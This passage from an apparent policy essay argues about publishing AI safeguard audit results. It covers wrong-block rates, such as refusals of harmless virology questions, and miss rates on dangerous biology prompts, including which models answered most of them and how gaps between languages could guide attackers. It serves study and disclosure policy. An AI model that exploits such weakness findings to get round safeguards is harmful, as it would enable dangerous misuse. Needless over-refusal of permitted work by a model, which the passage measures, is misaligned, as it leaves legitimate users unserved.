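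Lavinda recommends that programmes publish what share of awards lead to use, how long this takes, and whether the work is still going on after, say, 90 days. If the award is an exemption from a safeguard, the auditor should also send the same harmless requests from verified and unverified accounts and compare the results. This comparison would have revealed that, with Astra, individuals who passed OpenAI's checks for Daybreak Blue still faced the standard safeguards.

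### Would publishing error rates help attackers?

Audit results on wrong blocks would probably give attackers little help, although companies may object that attackers could exploit such an audit. An attacker who learns that a safeguard refuses 40% of harmless virology questions still doesn't know how to phrase a harmful question that gets past it.

Miss rates are more sensitive to publish, because they show where a safeguard is weak. Marshall and colleagues publish each model's rates but release the prompts only on request. They also withhold the name of one theme on which most of the 52 models answered every dangerous question. Researchers can still compare the models, and the developers can learn about that weakness privately.

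Attackers can use the published rates to identify the most permissive models, but they could easily do this by trying a few. In biology, they would also gain little from comparing models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time, and the best combination of six models raised the total only to 388.

The objection is strongest for miss rates by group. If a safeguard missed 2% of harmful requests in English and 20% in another language, attackers would learn from the published figures which language to use. A company could instead publish the rate of wrong blocks for each group and the overall miss rate, and give the miss rates by group only to a regulator or safety institute. That body could check whether they differ and publish the details once the company has fixed the weakness. Some risk would remain, because an unusually low rate of wrong blocks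 for one group may be a sign that the safeguard is lenient there.

Secrecy also hurts harmless users more than attackers. An attacker needs to find only one wording that gets past a safeguard, but biologists would need to test more than 1,500 requests to show that it wrongly blocks 3% of theirs, compared with 1% of everyone else's.
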